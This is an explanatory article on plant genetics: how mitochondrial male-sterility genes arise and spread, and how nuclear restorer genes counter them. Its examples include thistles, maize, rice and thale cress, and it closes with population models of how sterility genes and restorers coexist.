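Dias Mahadura and colleagues recorded the sex of about 27,500 plants from two thistle species in 411 European populations. They then counted viable seeds on equal numbers of females and hermaphrodites in 29 of those populations. In *Cirsium heterophyllum*, which flowers repeatedly, F was 3.77 and females made up 53% of the plants in an average population. In *C. palustre*, which flowers once and dies, F was 1.26 and females made up 19%.

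The advantage of *C. palustre* females came mostly from extra florets, the small flowers that make up a thistle head, which resources saved by not making pollen could explain. The advantage of *C. heterophyllum* females came mainly from a higher proportion of live seeds, which might instead reflect less inbreeding. In both species, insects that eat developing seeds also did less damage to females. Climate and soil explained little of the variation in how common females were. The species with the larger F had more females, as the theory would suggest, but two species are too few to establish the relationship.

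In the garden pink *Dianthus plumarius*, F is about 1.7, according to *Sexual dimorphism and female advantage hypothesis in the gynomonoecious-gynodioecious Dianthus plumarius (Caryophyllaceae)*. The study takes a value between 1 and 2 as a sign that mitochondrial genes are involved. But that inference depends on how often hermaphrodites pollinate themselves, because a nuclear gene could also spread at an F of 1.7 if *sd* is above 0.15. For *C. palustre*, *sd* would have to be above 0.37, and even that figure is too low if the viable seed count already includes some of the effects of inbreeding.

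Elsewhere the advantage is small or absent. *Sex-differential reproduction success and selection on floral traits in gynodioecious Salvia pratensis* describes a population of meadow clary, a wild sage, in which females set only slightly more fruit and seed than hermaphrodites. The females' flowers fit the visiting bumblebees better and picked up more pollen. But the bees tend to visit one flower after another on the same plant, so they probably ran out of pollen before they reached the last ones, and a female has no pollen of her own to make up the shortage. Botany One's *Maternal sex effects and inbreeding depression Fragaria* describes a population of wild strawberries in which females had no advantage in seed number. In such cases females might still persist if their seeds were of better quality, but *Seed germination of gynodioecious species* concludes from 235 case studies that better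 germination is rarely the reason females persist.

Most published values of F lie between 1 and 2, where a mitochondrial gene can spread but a nuclear one can't unless selfing produces less fit offspring. We would therefore expect mitochondrial genes to cause the sterility of most females. Dufay and Billard's 2012 survey of 49 gynodioecious species is consistent with this, listing 17 species with CMS and 7 with purely nuclear sterility, although the genetics of the other 25 were unknown.

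### New genes from pieces of old ones

These calculations take the sterility mutation as given. In plants, it is usually a new gene that forms in the mtDNA when pieces of existing genes join together.

Plant mtDNA is large, from 66,000 to 11.3 million base pairs, and its molecules often exchange segments. *Non-coding RNA may be associated with cytoplasmic male sterility in Silene vulgaris* describes how exchanges at short repeated sequences can join part of one gene to part of another, or to DNA of unknown origin. This sometimes creates a new open reading frame, a stretch of DNA that a cell can translate into protein. Biologists call such a composite chimeric. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review and Developmental Perspective on Origin of CMS Genes*, count at least 32 CMS genes from 13 crops, all of them chimeric.

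Most chimeric sequences probably never produce a protein, because they lack the signal that starts transcription. According to *Plant non-coding RNAs function in pollen development and male sterility*, those that cause sterility often lie next to an essential gene, and the cell copies both into the same RNA. Many of the proteins have segments that anchor them in a membrane. The plant usually keeps intact copies of the genes that supplied the pieces, as Bhattacharya, Nitnavare and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cytoplasmic male sterility-based hybrids*. It can therefore still respire, and the sterility results from what the new protein does.

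Experiments with mustard support this account. In *MutS HOMOLOG1 silencing mediates ORF220 substoichiometric shifting and causes male sterility*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2015) inserted a chimeric gene, *ORF220*, into the nuclear genome of thale cress, with or without a sequence that directs the protein into mitochondria. When the gene was active throughout the plant, 17 plants with the directing sequence were male-sterile, and none without it were. The protein therefore caused male sterility only when it was directed into mitochondria.

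A rearranged mtDNA can persist in a plant lineage at very low copy number and then become common, or become rare again. The nuclear gene *MSH1* normally limits such rearrangements. When Zhao and colleagues silenced it in fertile mustard, *ORF220* copy number rose, and two of four independent lines produced male-sterile plants. These plants made no seeds on their own but did when given pollen from normal plants.

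The reverse change also happened, without any intervention. Sterile mustard plants occasionally set a few seeds, and two of 53 such seeds grew into plants with normal pollen. One of the two had fertile descendants for three generations, but its pollen did not restore fertility in crosses with the sterile line. A nuclear restorer would have passed through the pollen, so the change must have been in the cytoplasm. The plant had less active *ORF220* than the sterile line. Competition among mtDNA copies can therefore influence whether a plant is female, independently of selection among plants.

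### Texas maize

In the mid-1930s P. C. Mangelsdorf found male-sterile maize at the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station, in a variety called Mexican June and two others descended from it. *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn* reports that the sterility was cytoplasmic. Texas plants became the source of CMS-T, a type of sterility that breeders soon found valuable.

Hybrids between two maize varieties often yield more than either parent. To produce hybrid seed, growers had to remove the pollen-bearing tassels from one variety so that the other would pollinate it. From the 1950s they could instead use CMS-T plants, which make no pollen, so every seed on them is a hybrid.

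The gene responsible is *T-urf13*, which in 1986 became the first CMS gene to be identified. It is a chimeric gene derived partly from *atp6*, which encodes a subunit of the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. *T-urf13* encodes a protein, URF13, that lies in the inner membrane of the mitochondrion. Respiration builds up a voltage across this membrane that powers the ATP-making enzyme, so a protein that made the membrane leak would reduce the cell's energy supply.

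The anther, the part of the flower that makes pollen, has an inner lining called the tapetum. The tapetum uses a lot of energy to feed the developing pollen, then dies at a set time, and its remains contribute to the pollen. Bhattacharya and colleagues write that the mitochondria in the anthers of CMS-T maize divided rapidly and then stopped working properly, which left too little ATP for the anther to develop. Based on such observations, Warmke and Lee proposed in 1978 that an energy shortage causes the sterility. On this view, URF13 slightly impairs mitochondria throughout the plant, but only the anther needs enough energy for this to matter, so the tapetum fails, and so does the pollen.

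URF13 may also poison cells directly. It is toxic to the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, as are the proteins encoded by several other CMS genes, including *orf138* from radish. But there is little direct evidence that these proteins are toxic to plant cells, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*.

In the early 1970s, southern corn leaf blight did widespread damage to maize with the Texas cytoplasm, and growers turned to other types of male sterility. The fungus that causes the blight makes a toxin that binds to URF13 and opens pores in the inner mitochondrial membrane. Since the disease attacks leaves, they must contain URF13 too, but it does little harm there until the toxin arrives. A substance found only in anthers might have the same effect on URF13 there. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention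 a similar general theory that CMS genes damage mitochondria by interacting with products specific to the anther.

### Wild rice with failed pollen

Researchers know the sequence of events better in rice. In 1970 a team led by the breeder Yuan Longping found a wild rice plant with failed pollen in Sanya, on China's Hainan island. *Unraveling Advances in Rice Male Sterility Systems* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that breeders had developed the first sterile line from this plant by 1972 and have since used it in more than 300 hybrid combinations.

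The breeding method requires three lines. The sterile line can't reproduce by itself, so breeders pollinate it with a maintainer line, which has the same nuclear genes but normal mtDNA. The resulting seeds grow into more sterile plants. To produce seed for farmers, breeders pollinate the sterile line with a restorer line instead. The farmers' plants inherit a restorer gene, so they make the pollen the crop needs to produce grain.

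The sterility gene is called *WA352* (or *WA352c*). It consists of pieces of three mitochondrial reading frames and a short sequence of unknown origin. Its protein accumulates mainly in the tapetum, just before the cells that will become pollen go through meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes. There it binds to COX11, a protein encoded by a nuclear gene. COX11 helps to assemble one of the enzyme complexes of respiration and to break down hydrogen peroxide, a reactive by-product.

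*Workable male sterility systems for hybrid rice* describes the likely effects. COX11 can't help remove hydrogen peroxide while WA352 is attached to it, so reactive oxygen compounds build up in the tapetum. These make the mitochondrial membranes more permeable, and the protein cytochrome *c* escapes into the rest of the cell, where it triggers programmed cell death, the orderly process by which cells destroy themselves. The tapetum normally dies this way, but now it dies too early. The pollen loses its source of food and stops developing while each grain still has a single nucleus.

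Three findings fit this account. Levels of reactive oxygen were raised in the tapetum of a sterile line but not in that of its maintainer. The two lines have the same nuclear genes, so the difference must come from the cytoplasm. Cell death in the tapetum began at about the time WA352 accumulated. When researchers reduced COX11 in the tapetum of rice without using *WA352*, the pollen developed abnormally.

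An experiment with thale cress gave a different result. According to *The Arabidopsis COX11 Homolog is Essential for Cytochrome c Oxidase Activity*, more than 95% of the pollen remained viable when researchers lowered COX11 levels, although fewer grains germinated. The reduction may have been too small, or COX11 may matter less in the tapetum of thale cress.

The protein made by another rice sterility gene, *orf312*, contains nearly the same two regions that attach WA352 to COX11. Yet *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility-Associated Mitochondrial Gene orf312 Derived from Rice* reports that plants with this gene produce normal-looking pollen that fills with starch, and are sterile because their anthers don't open. If this protein also binds COX11, binding alone does not determine how the plant becomes sterile.

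### A gene assembled in steps

*WA352* also provides the best evidence of how a sterility gene originates. In *Multi-step formation, evolution, and functionalization of new cytoplasmic male sterility genes*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2017) searched the mtDNA of wild and cultivated rice for related sequences. They found 11 rearranged structures and used them to reconstruct the gene's history. Several rounds of rearrangement in the wild rice *Oryza rufipogon* brought the gene's pieces together, and some of the resulting molecules changed greatly in copy number.

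Tang and colleagues call two of the structures protogenes. The plant makes RNA from them, but they do not cause sterility. Their proteins appear to contain a part that keeps them inactive. Small changes in the sequence could remove this part's effect, allowing the proteins to bind COX11 and kill the tapetum early. A sterility gene can therefore arise in stages rather than in one improbable step, because a harmless version can persist in the mtDNA until a few more mutations activate it.

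Selection had also removed many changes from the parts of these genes that encode the COX11-binding regions. This would make sense if sterility helped plants carrying the genes make more seeds. But some related sequences don't cause sterility, so the regions may also have had another use.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Chicken or egg?*, describe *WA352* as relatively recent in *O. rufipogon*. Its history does not establish its age in years, but it is certainly far younger than the partnership between mitochondria and their hosts. New sterility genes have therefore kept arising long after the two genomes became dependent on each other. Other rice sterility genes also vary a good deal. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a comparison of more than 590 mitochondrial genomes from wild and cultivated rice, in which researchers found 11 versions of the gene *orf79*.

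Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a more sudden origin. They observe that most types of CMS in crops first appeared after crosses between species or distant varieties. These include about 80% of the 84 original sources in American maize, though that figure also counts crosses within a species. They suggest that foreign nuclear genes disturb the mtDNA while the hybrid seed germinates, and that the resulting rearrangements create sterility genes. The *MSH1* experiments show that a nuclear change can have this kind of effect.

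However, a wide cross can also produce sterile plants by separating an existing sterility gene from its restorers, without a new rearrangement, as probably happens in the monkeyflower hybrids. The crossing records are consistent with both explanations. The related structures in wild rice suggest that the parts of *WA352* existed before breeders worked with the gene.

### Why the anthers suffer

Plants transcribe CMS genes in nearly all their tissues, yet the harm appears mainly in the anthers. Rice makes *WA352* RNA throughout the plant, but researchers find the protein in anthers and not in leaves. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) attribute this difference to ubiquitin-mediated degradation of the protein (*Ubiquitin-mediated degradation restricts spatiotemporal accumulation of the cytoplasmic male sterility protein WA352*).

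Cells mark unwanted proteins for destruction with a small protein called ubiquitin. Zhang and colleagues identified three proteins that help mark WA352 with ubiquitin by recognising the end of WA352 that anchors it in the membrane. Cells in leaves and stems therefore destroy WA352. Just before meiosis in the anther, the genes for the three proteins become less active, and WA352 accumulates.

The researchers tested this by giving rice plants a version of the WA352 protein that lacked the first 150 of its 352 amino acids. The plants could not destroy this version, and it accumulated outside the anthers as well. Reactive oxygen rose sharply, and the plants grew slowly. WA352 can harm other tissues, and plants with the full-length protein stay healthy because they destroy it there. This protection also helps *WA352* spread, since a stunted plant would probably make fewer seeds. It is still unclear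 why the marking genes become less active in anthers at that stage.

This explanation does not apply to every sterility gene. The radish protein ORF138 is present in almost all tissues, and the blight epidemic implies that URF13 is present in maize leaves. These plants tolerate the protein outside the anther, so something must make the anther more sensitive. The most common suggestion is that the anther needs a lot of energy. Another type of rice sterility provides some support for this, because its CMS protein attaches to complex III of the respiratory chain and makes the complex less active. In yet another type, a signal from the cytoplasm appears to change the activity of a nuclear gene.

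A recent study of *orf138* shows how hard it is to identify what makes the pollen fail. Wang and colleagues compared the anthers of sterile oilseed rape, which breeders had given the radish cytoplasm, with those of its fertile maintainer line. The sterile plants had more 3-hydroxypropionic acid, and when the researchers sprayed rape plants with large amounts of it, starch built up abnormally in the pollen or in smaller amounts than normal. But the flower buds of sterile plants contained only 8.1% more of the acid than normal buds, and their stems and leaves also had raised levels. The acid may contribute to pollen failure, but its presence alone can't explain why the rest of the plant stays healthy.

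Selection may explain part of the pattern, whatever the mechanism. Rearrangements of mtDNA are random, so some presumably produce proteins that damage leaves, roots or seeds. Selection removes rearrangements that reduce seed output, but one that damages only pollen can spread if F is high enough. The genes that botanists find in wild plants are therefore a biased sample of those that arise. For example, a rearrangement that produced the shortened form of WA352 would slow its carriers' growth and probably disappear before anyone noticed it.

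## How nuclear restorer genes bring pollen back

When a mitochondrial gene stops a plant from making pollen, the plant's nuclear genes can be passed on only through its ovules. A nuclear gene that restores pollen production can be passed on through pollen as well, and its advantage grows as female plants become more common.

### Why selection favours restorers

In the earlier example, where half the plants are female and F is 1.2, each hermaphrodite transmits 0.5 sets of nuclear genes through its own seeds and 1.1 through the seeds it fathers, or 1.6 in all, while each female transmits 0.6. If a restorer makes a hermaphrodite of a plant that would otherwise be female, the plant's nuclear genes lose 0.1 through seeds and gain 1.1 through pollen, so selection on the nuclear genome favours the restorer. The plant's mtDNA gains nothing from the pollen, and its transmission falls from 1.2 seeds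 to 1.

The size of the advantage depends on *x*, the share of plants that are female. A restorer does nothing in plants with normal mtDNA, which make pollen anyway. Suppose it is rare and equally common in plants with and without the sterility gene. All its carriers are then hermaphrodites, and its growth in one generation is the hermaphrodite total, 1 + *x*F / (2(1 − *x*)), divided by the average for all plants, 1 + *x*(F − 1).

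| Share of females | Hermaphrodite total | Female total | Average | Growth of a rare restorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.006 | 0.6 | 1.002 | × 1.004 |
| 10% | 1.07 | 0.6 | 1.02 | × 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | × 1.45 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 0.6 | 1.18 | × 5.4 |

If a new restorer gene has no harmful effects, it becomes 0.4% more common per generation when 1% of the plants are female, and 45% more common when half are. At the lower rate, chance will probably eliminate it.

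Selection favors restorers even when every flower gets enough pollen, because the remaining pollen-bearing plants father all the seeds in the population. Gaborieau and Brown (2016), in *Comparative genomic analysis of the compound Brassica napus Rf locus*, attribute this selection to a shortage of pollen, which would strengthen it because females would then set fewer seeds.

### How a restorer protein finds its target

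Most identified restorer genes encode pentatricopeptide repeat (PPR) proteins, which bind specific RNA sequences in mitochondria or chloroplasts. Most eukaryotes have only a few PPR genes, but plants have a great many.

The cell makes a PPR protein in the cytosol, the fluid around its organelles. A short sequence at the front of the protein directs it into the mitochondrion, where it meets the RNA copied from mtDNA. Gaborieau, Brown and Mireau (2016) describe in *The Propensity of Pentatricopeptide Repeat Genes to Evolve into Restorers* how the protein recognises a particular RNA. The protein consists of up to 30 repeats in a row, each typically 35 amino acids long. Together the repeats form a positively charged surface that RNA sticks to. Each repeat pairs with one nucleotide, and the amino acids at two positions in the repeat largely determine which one.

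A protein with 18 repeats can therefore recognise a sequence of about 18 nucleotides. A given sequence of that length would occur by chance about once in 69 billion positions (4^18), which is far more than the length of any known plant mtDNA. In practice, recognition is looser, and some PPR proteins bind several RNAs.

*The Rf and Rf-like PPR in higher plants* (Dahan and Mireau, 2013) lists three things that can happen to the RNA next: it is cut, it breaks down, or it stays intact but the cell can't translate it. The radish restorer *Rfo* prevents translation, and rice has examples of the other two.

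In BT male-sterile rice, the cell copies the sterility gene *orf79* into the same RNA as *atp6*, an essential gene. Two neighbouring restorers act on this RNA. The protein from *Rf1a* causes a cut at a specific place, which leaves shorter pieces. The protein from *Rf1b* makes the whole RNA break down without leaving such pieces. When a plant has both restorers, the *Rf1a* protein acts first. The *Rf1b* protein can't break down the resulting pieces, probably because the cut removes the sequence it needs.

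*Rf1a* also restores pollen in a second type of rice, Honglian, where researchers first named it *Rf5*. There its PPR protein joins another protein, GRP162, instead of binding the sterility gene's RNA directly. GRP162 binds the RNA but lacks the sequence that would take it into a mitochondrion. Gaborieau and colleagues report a suggestion that the PPR protein brings it in.

Several restorers act at different stages against *WA352*, the sterility gene that breeders took from wild rice. A 2026 review, *Pentatricopeptide repeat proteins in crops*, reports that the protein from *Rf4* lowers the amount of *WA352* RNA to about 20% of normal, though how it does so is unclear. *Rf3* prevents the WA352 protein from accumulating without affecting the RNA. A third protein, RF20, competes with WA352 for COX11, the protein that WA352 disables.

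The most detailed recent case concerns *orf312*, the rice gene that keeps the anthers from opening although the pollen looks normal. In *A Pentatricopeptide Repeat Protein Restores Fertility in Tadukan‐Type Cytoplasmic Male Sterile Rice*, Takatsuka, Iwai and colleagues (2025) used crosses to trace its restorer to a stretch of chromosome 10 that contains a cluster of ten PPR genes. They inserted six of the ten into sterile plants, one gene at a time. Five had no effect. Most of the 27 plants that received the sixth, *PPR796*, opened their anthers, and four set seed in more than 90% of their flowers, compared with at most 3% in the original sterile line.

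Takatsuka and colleagues tested whether the PPR796 protein binds *orf312* RNA directly by mixing it with five short pieces of that RNA. It bound only the three that contained a predicted 18-nucleotide target. In fertile plants the RNA usually ended 169 nucleotides early, inside the protein-coding sequence, so PPR796 apparently causes a cut there.

Cutting may not be the whole explanation, because the fertile plants with an inserted *PPR796* still had a lot of uncut *orf312* RNA. Takatsuka and colleagues suggest that PPR796 also blocks translation, as *Rfo* does in radish, but they have not measured the ORF312 protein. The natural restorer line had much less uncut RNA, so it probably has another gene that helps.

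### Restorers that work in other ways

Some restorers work without changing the sterility gene's RNA. Maize with the Texas cytoplasm recovers its pollen with the help of *Rf2*, which encodes an aldehyde dehydrogenase, an enzyme that breaks down reactive compounds called aldehydes. The plant still makes the usual amount of the sterility protein URF13, according to *What Does the Molecular Genetics of Different Types of Restorer-of-Fertility Genes Imply?*, a 2020 review. The enzyme probably limits the damage URF13 does. In sugar beet, the restorer's protein attaches to the sterility protein and changes how copies of it assemble in the mitochondrial membrane.

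A restorer can even be a broken gene. *Mutations in nuclear genes encoding mitochondrial ribosome proteins restore pollen fertility* (Wang, Williams-Carrier and colleagues, 2024) traced two restorers in another type of male-sterile maize, CMS-S, to transposons, stretches of DNA that can insert themselves elsewhere in the genome. The transposons had landed in nuclear genes for two proteins of the mitochondrial ribosome. Pollen with either mutation contains less of the proteins that mtDNA encodes, presumably including the one that causes sterility. The pollen still functions, so it apparently needs less of the respiratory proteins than it normally has.

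In CMS-S, each pollen grain survives or collapses according to its own genes. A plant with one damaged and one normal copy of the ribosomal gene therefore produces about half good pollen, and all the good pollen carries the damaged copy. When the researchers used such plants as fathers in two generations of crosses, all 41 offspring they tested had inherited the damaged copy of one of the genes, instead of the usual half. However, seeds with two damaged copies die, and in plants with normal mtDNA the mutant pollen fathers fewer offspring than other pollen.

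Such mutations are not especially rare. *Restorer-of-Fertility Mutations Recovered in Transposon-Active Lines of S Male-Sterile Maize*, an earlier study of the same sterility, found ten stable ones in maize with active transposons, and many of the restorers it recovered killed seeds. Selection can favour a crude restorer of this kind while it is rare, but unlike a PPR protein that recognises a single RNA, it can never spread to both copies of the gene in every plant.

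### Sterility hidden by restorers

Once every plant in a population has two copies of a restorer, the restorer is fixed and the sterility is hidden, as it probably is in the European wild radishes. Botanists call this cryptic male sterility. If the sterility gene has no other effects, it no longer changes how many seeds its carriers make, so its frequency drifts by chance.

Crosses with plants that lack the restorer bring the sterility back. Suppose a mother has the sterility gene and two copies of a dominant restorer, and the father has neither. Each of their offspring has one copy of the restorer and makes pollen. If these offspring breed with one another, a quarter of the next generation inherits no restorer, and that quarter is male-sterile because the whole generation has the grandmother's mtDNA. The reverse cross, with the plant that lacks the sterility gene as mother, produces no sterile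 plants.

Aalto, Koelewijn and Savolainen (2013), in *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Contributes to Hybrid Incompatibility Between Subspecies of Arabidopsis lyrata*, found nearly this pattern in lyrate rockcress, a small wildflower. They crossed two subspecies in both directions, and almost a quarter of the second generation was male-sterile, but only in one direction of the cross. In one of four crosses back to the parent subspecies, almost half the plants were sterile, as expected when one parent has a single copy of the restorer and the other has none.

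Thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a relative of this plant, is a harder test because it nearly always pollinates itself and nobody had found females in it. Gobron, Waszczak and colleagues (2013), in *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past*, crossed a strain from Tajikistan, Sha, with one from Italy, Mr-0. The offspring set no seed when Sha was the mother, but were fully fertile when Mr-0 was. The sterile plants did set seed when given pollen from fertile plants, so only their male function had failed.

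The researchers then pollinated the sterile plants with Sha again, and 44 of 189 offspring were sterile or nearly so. This is close to the quarter expected if sterility requires two separate nuclear variants from Mr-0, each with an even chance of being passed on. Gobron and colleagues located the two variants on chromosomes 1 and 3. The versions in Sha keep its own pollen working. Unlike most restorers, they are recessive, so sterility appeared in the first generation.

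To find the mitochondrial gene, Gobron and colleagues compared Sha with a strain from Kazakhstan whose cytoplasm is nearly identical but doesn't cause sterility. The only relevant difference was a rearranged stretch of mtDNA containing a new gene, *orf117Sha*. Among the strains they had crossed with Mr-0, all those with a sterilising cytoplasm had this gene and none of the others did. They didn't remove the gene to see whether fertility returned, so the evidence is an association. The association is strong, though, because the predicted protein is 56% identical to one from a related plant, and that plant's protein kills pollen in thale cress when directed into mitochondria.

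The gene turned up in 32 of 240 strains from around the world. All 32 belonged to a single genetic group, mainly from Central Asia, and made up about a third of that group. In one wild population in Tajikistan, 11 of the 25 plants sampled had the gene and the other 14 had a different cytoplasm.

The sterility gene could hardly have spread in thale cress today, because the plants now mostly pollinate themselves. Self-pollination lowers the number of seeds a female must produce for the gene to spread, but it also leaves very little pollen to reach her. Gobron and colleagues therefore think the gene spread when thale cress plants still mostly pollinated each other, a period that ended at least 320,000 years ago by the estimates they cite. On this view, the species once had females, which disappeared as restorer genes spread and brought pollen back.

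Restorers are much more widespread than the gene they suppress. Laboratories had crossed Sha with about 40 other strains without reporting any male-sterile offspring. Because restorers might have masked sterility in the first generation, Gobron and colleagues crossed Sha with seven strains and then replaced most of the Sha nuclear genes by repeated backcrossing. Only one of the seven combinations became sterile. The other six strains have restorers, even though all six belong to genetic groups that lack *orf117Sha*.

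Plants may have a restorer for a sterility gene they lack because the gene was once common in their ancestors and then disappeared. Or restorers may have spread into these groups through crosses, without the mtDNA that carries the sterility gene. A third possibility is that the restorers are older than the sterility gene and spread for some other reason.

### Did sterility genes or restorers come first?

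In *Chicken or egg?*, Wang and colleagues compare two accounts of where restorers come from. In the arms-race account, a mitochondrial sterility gene appears first, and selection then favours nuclear changes that suppress it. New sterility genes later arise that the existing restorers can't suppress, and new restorers evolve in response. In the pre-adaptation account, the nuclear gene already does some other job in the mitochondrion and happens to suppress the sterility gene when it arises.

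The best evidence for an arms race comes from the family of PPR genes that includes most known restorers. Dahan and Mireau report that most plant genomes have 10 to 30 of these restorer-like genes. They often lie in clusters because genes duplicate and the copies end up side by side. The cluster that contains *Rf1a* and *Rf1b* has nine PPR genes, and a cluster in monkeyflowers has 17. Duplication provides spare copies that can change without the plant losing the original function.

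In oilseed rape, Gaborieau and Brown found restorer-like genes that are scattered among other genes, lack introns and are surrounded by different DNA. This suggests that the cell copied them from RNA back into DNA at new places. Oilseed rape also has two related sterility genes, *orf222* and *orf224*, whose restorers are alternative versions of the same chromosome region, so both pairs of sterility gene and restorer seem to have evolved fairly recently.

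Most PPR genes change little between species because selection removes most mutations that alter their proteins, but restorer-like genes show a different pattern. In *Selection patterns on restorer-like genes reveal a conflict*, Fujii, Bond and Small (2011) counted the nucleotide changes that alter an amino acid and those that don't. A high ratio of the first to the second suggests that selection has favoured change. Signs of such selection were 5 to 15 times as probable at three positions in each repeat as elsewhere. Later work showed that these positions help to recognise RNA. Selection has therefore repeatedly changed which RNA these proteins bind, as expected if their targets kept changing.

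Huynh, Melonek and colleagues (2023) compared 219 plant genomes in *A unique C-terminal domain contributes to the molecular function*. They found significantly more restorer-like genes in genera with bisexual flowers than in genera whose flowers are either male or female. This difference is consistent with these genes helping to restore male fertility, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

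The rice restorers show what one step in an arms race might look like. PPR796 and the *Rf4* protein are 98% identical over most of their length, and their predicted targets, in *orf312* and *WA352* respectively, differ at only two of 18 nucleotides. Both restorers could have evolved from a duplicated gene through a few mutations, as related sterility genes appeared in different rice lineages.

*Rf4* is also one of the main examples for the pre-adaptation account. Wang and colleagues point out that working and non-working versions of it occur in ancient wild rice species, while *WA352* seems to have arisen fairly recently in one of them. If so, *Rf4* is older than the gene it suppresses and must first have had another function. Maize *Rf2* fits the account better, because plants without a working copy develop abnormally even when they have no sterility gene. Arakawa, Sugaya and colleagues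 (2019) report in *How did a duplicated gene copy evolve into a restorer-of-fertility gene* that the sugar beet restorer resembles *Oma1*, a gene for quality control of the inner mitochondrial membrane.

But an old restorer may have originally targeted an earlier sterility gene. Toriyama, Iwai and colleagues (2026), in *Non-functional allele of RESTORER OF FERTILITY 4 is functional*, studied the version of *Rf4* in japonica rice, one of the main types of Asian rice. This version can't restore fertility to plants with *WA352*, so researchers had regarded it as non-functional. Japonica mtDNA contains another gene, *orf288*, which resembles part of *WA352*. It is harmless in japonica plants, but it causes male sterility when breeders replace the japonica nuclear genome with that of African rice.

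Toriyama and colleagues disabled three restorer-like genes in japonica rice, separately and in combination. They detected *orf288* RNA in the anthers only when the *Rf4* version was disabled, so this supposedly useless gene suppresses *orf288*, a hidden sterility gene. African rice, which lacks *orf288*, has only broken versions of all three genes.

This weakens the argument from the age of *Rf4*. The gene could be older than *WA352* and still have arisen from conflict with a relative of *WA352*. The experiment doesn't settle whether it did, because the altered plants remained fertile, setting seed in 79 to 94% of their flowers. They had less *orf288* RNA than the sterile plants with African nuclear genes, so at least one other gene probably also lowers the amount of that RNA. It remains unknown whether *orf288* ever made japonica's ancestors sterile.

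The two accounts can both be true, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. PPR proteins processed mitochondrial RNA long before any of the known sterility genes arose, so in that sense every PPR restorer had a predecessor with another function. But it is still unclear in each case whether the version that restores pollen arose before or after its target. Signs of selection across the whole PPR family can't resolve this, because they show only that the genes changed repeatedly.

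Dating the sterility gene and its restorer on the same family tree would help. If the restorer arose in response to the sterility gene, the restoring version should be younger than that gene and show signs of recent selection mainly where the gene occurs, as in the monkeyflowers at Iron Mountain. If the restorer was pre-adapted, it should also occur in lineages that never had the sterility gene, and disabling it there should do some harm. Finding restorers in plants without the sterility gene is not enough, as thale cress shows, because a lineage can lose the gene and keep the restorer. For *Rf4*, the most useful plants to study would be wild rice whose ancestors had neither *WA352* nor a related gene such as *orf288*.

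## How sterility genes and restorers coexist: models and a snail experiment

Selection favours restorers wherever there are females, so they should spread until every plant makes pollen again. This seems to have happened in thale cress and the European wild radishes, but many other species still have females. According to *Do Genetic Drift and Gene Flow Affect the Geographic Distribution*, females make up about a quarter of the plants in an average gynodioecious species, and in some species their share ranges from 0 to 100% among populations. Most models explain how sterility genes and restorers can coexist by assuming that both have some harmful effect on the plants that carry them.

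### A cycle in four steps

Laugier's thesis on a freshwater snail, *Evolution expérimentale de la gynodioécie chez un animal et conflits nucléo-cytoplasmiques* (2024), reviews these models and describes the cycle many of them predict. The cycle begins in a population where most plants have normal mtDNA and the sterility gene and its restorer are both rare.

The sterility gene spreads first, because females make more seeds than hermaphrodites. As females become common, the restorer spreads too, because its carriers make pollen. Eventually most plants with the sterility gene are restored hermaphrodites, which have no seed advantage. If the gene also slightly harms its carriers, they now make fewer seeds than plants with normal mtDNA, and the gene declines. By then most copies of the restorer are in plants that would make pollen without it. If the restorer harms those plants, it declines as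 well, and the sterility gene can spread again.

A short calculation shows why the third step requires restored plants to make fewer seeds than plants with normal mtDNA. Suppose that a share *r* of the plants with the sterility gene have the restorer, and that these restored plants make a fraction *c* fewer seeds. If a normal hermaphrodite makes one seed, plants with the sterility gene make (1 − *r*)F + *r*(1 − *c*) on average. The gene declines when this average is below 1, which means when *r* is greater than (F − 1)/(F − 1 + *c*). If F is 1.2 and *c* is 0.2, the gene declines once more than half of its carriers are restored. If *c* is only 0.05, more than 80% must be restored. If *c* is zero, the gene's advantage shrinks towards nothing as the restorer spreads, but selection never makes the gene decline.

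Even a small reduction in carriers' seed and pollen can cancel a restorer's advantage. In the earlier example, a rare restorer became 0.4% more common per generation when 1% of the plants were female. That gain would disappear if carriers with normal mtDNA produced about 0.4% less seed and pollen. When 10% of the plants are female, the reduction would have to be about 5%.

It also matters which plants bear the cost of restoration. Laugier describes three possibilities.

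| Cost of restoration | Restorer carriers that bear it | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Those with normal mtDNA | The sterility gene and the restorer can coexist |
| Expressed | Those with the sterility gene | No lasting coexistence, in a 2007 model by Dufaÿ and colleagues |
| Constitutive | All of them | Coexistence under the widest range of conditions |

An expressed cost fails because it disappears along with the sterility gene. Once that gene is rare, nothing makes the restorer decline.

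The cycles can continue indefinitely in a 1991 model by Gouyon, Vichot and Van Damme, but in several other models they slowly die down to a stable mixture. If F is large compared with the harm the sterility gene does, normal mtDNA disappears and only the restorer continues to vary. A botanist who crossed plants from such a population would find purely nuclear inheritance, even though a mitochondrial gene causes the sterility. Frank noticed a similar problem in the 1989 simulations, where crosses among a sample of the plants would have suggested a different kind of genetic control from the one Frank had put into the model. Botanists may therefore have listed some species as having nuclear sterility when the cause is mitochondrial.

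### Without the costs

Budar, Touzet and De Paepe (2003), in *The nucleo-mitochondrial conflict in cytoplasmic male sterilities revisited*, write that male sterility may persist in a population if females have an advantage and restorers are selected against where the matching sterility gene is absent. Without that selection against restorers, they spread to every plant and the females disappear, as *Silene, a versatile model system*, a 2026 review of the campions and their relatives, also points out.

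Simulations in *Widespread male sterility and trioecy in androdioecious Mercurialis annua* (2024) gave the same result for annual mercury, a weed in which males can occur alongside females and hermaphrodites. All three sexes persisted only if the restorer reduced the fitness of plants carrying it. The simulations matched the proportions of each sex found in the field only when this reduction was between 0.15 and 0.4. These values come from fitting the model, so the actual reduction could be different.

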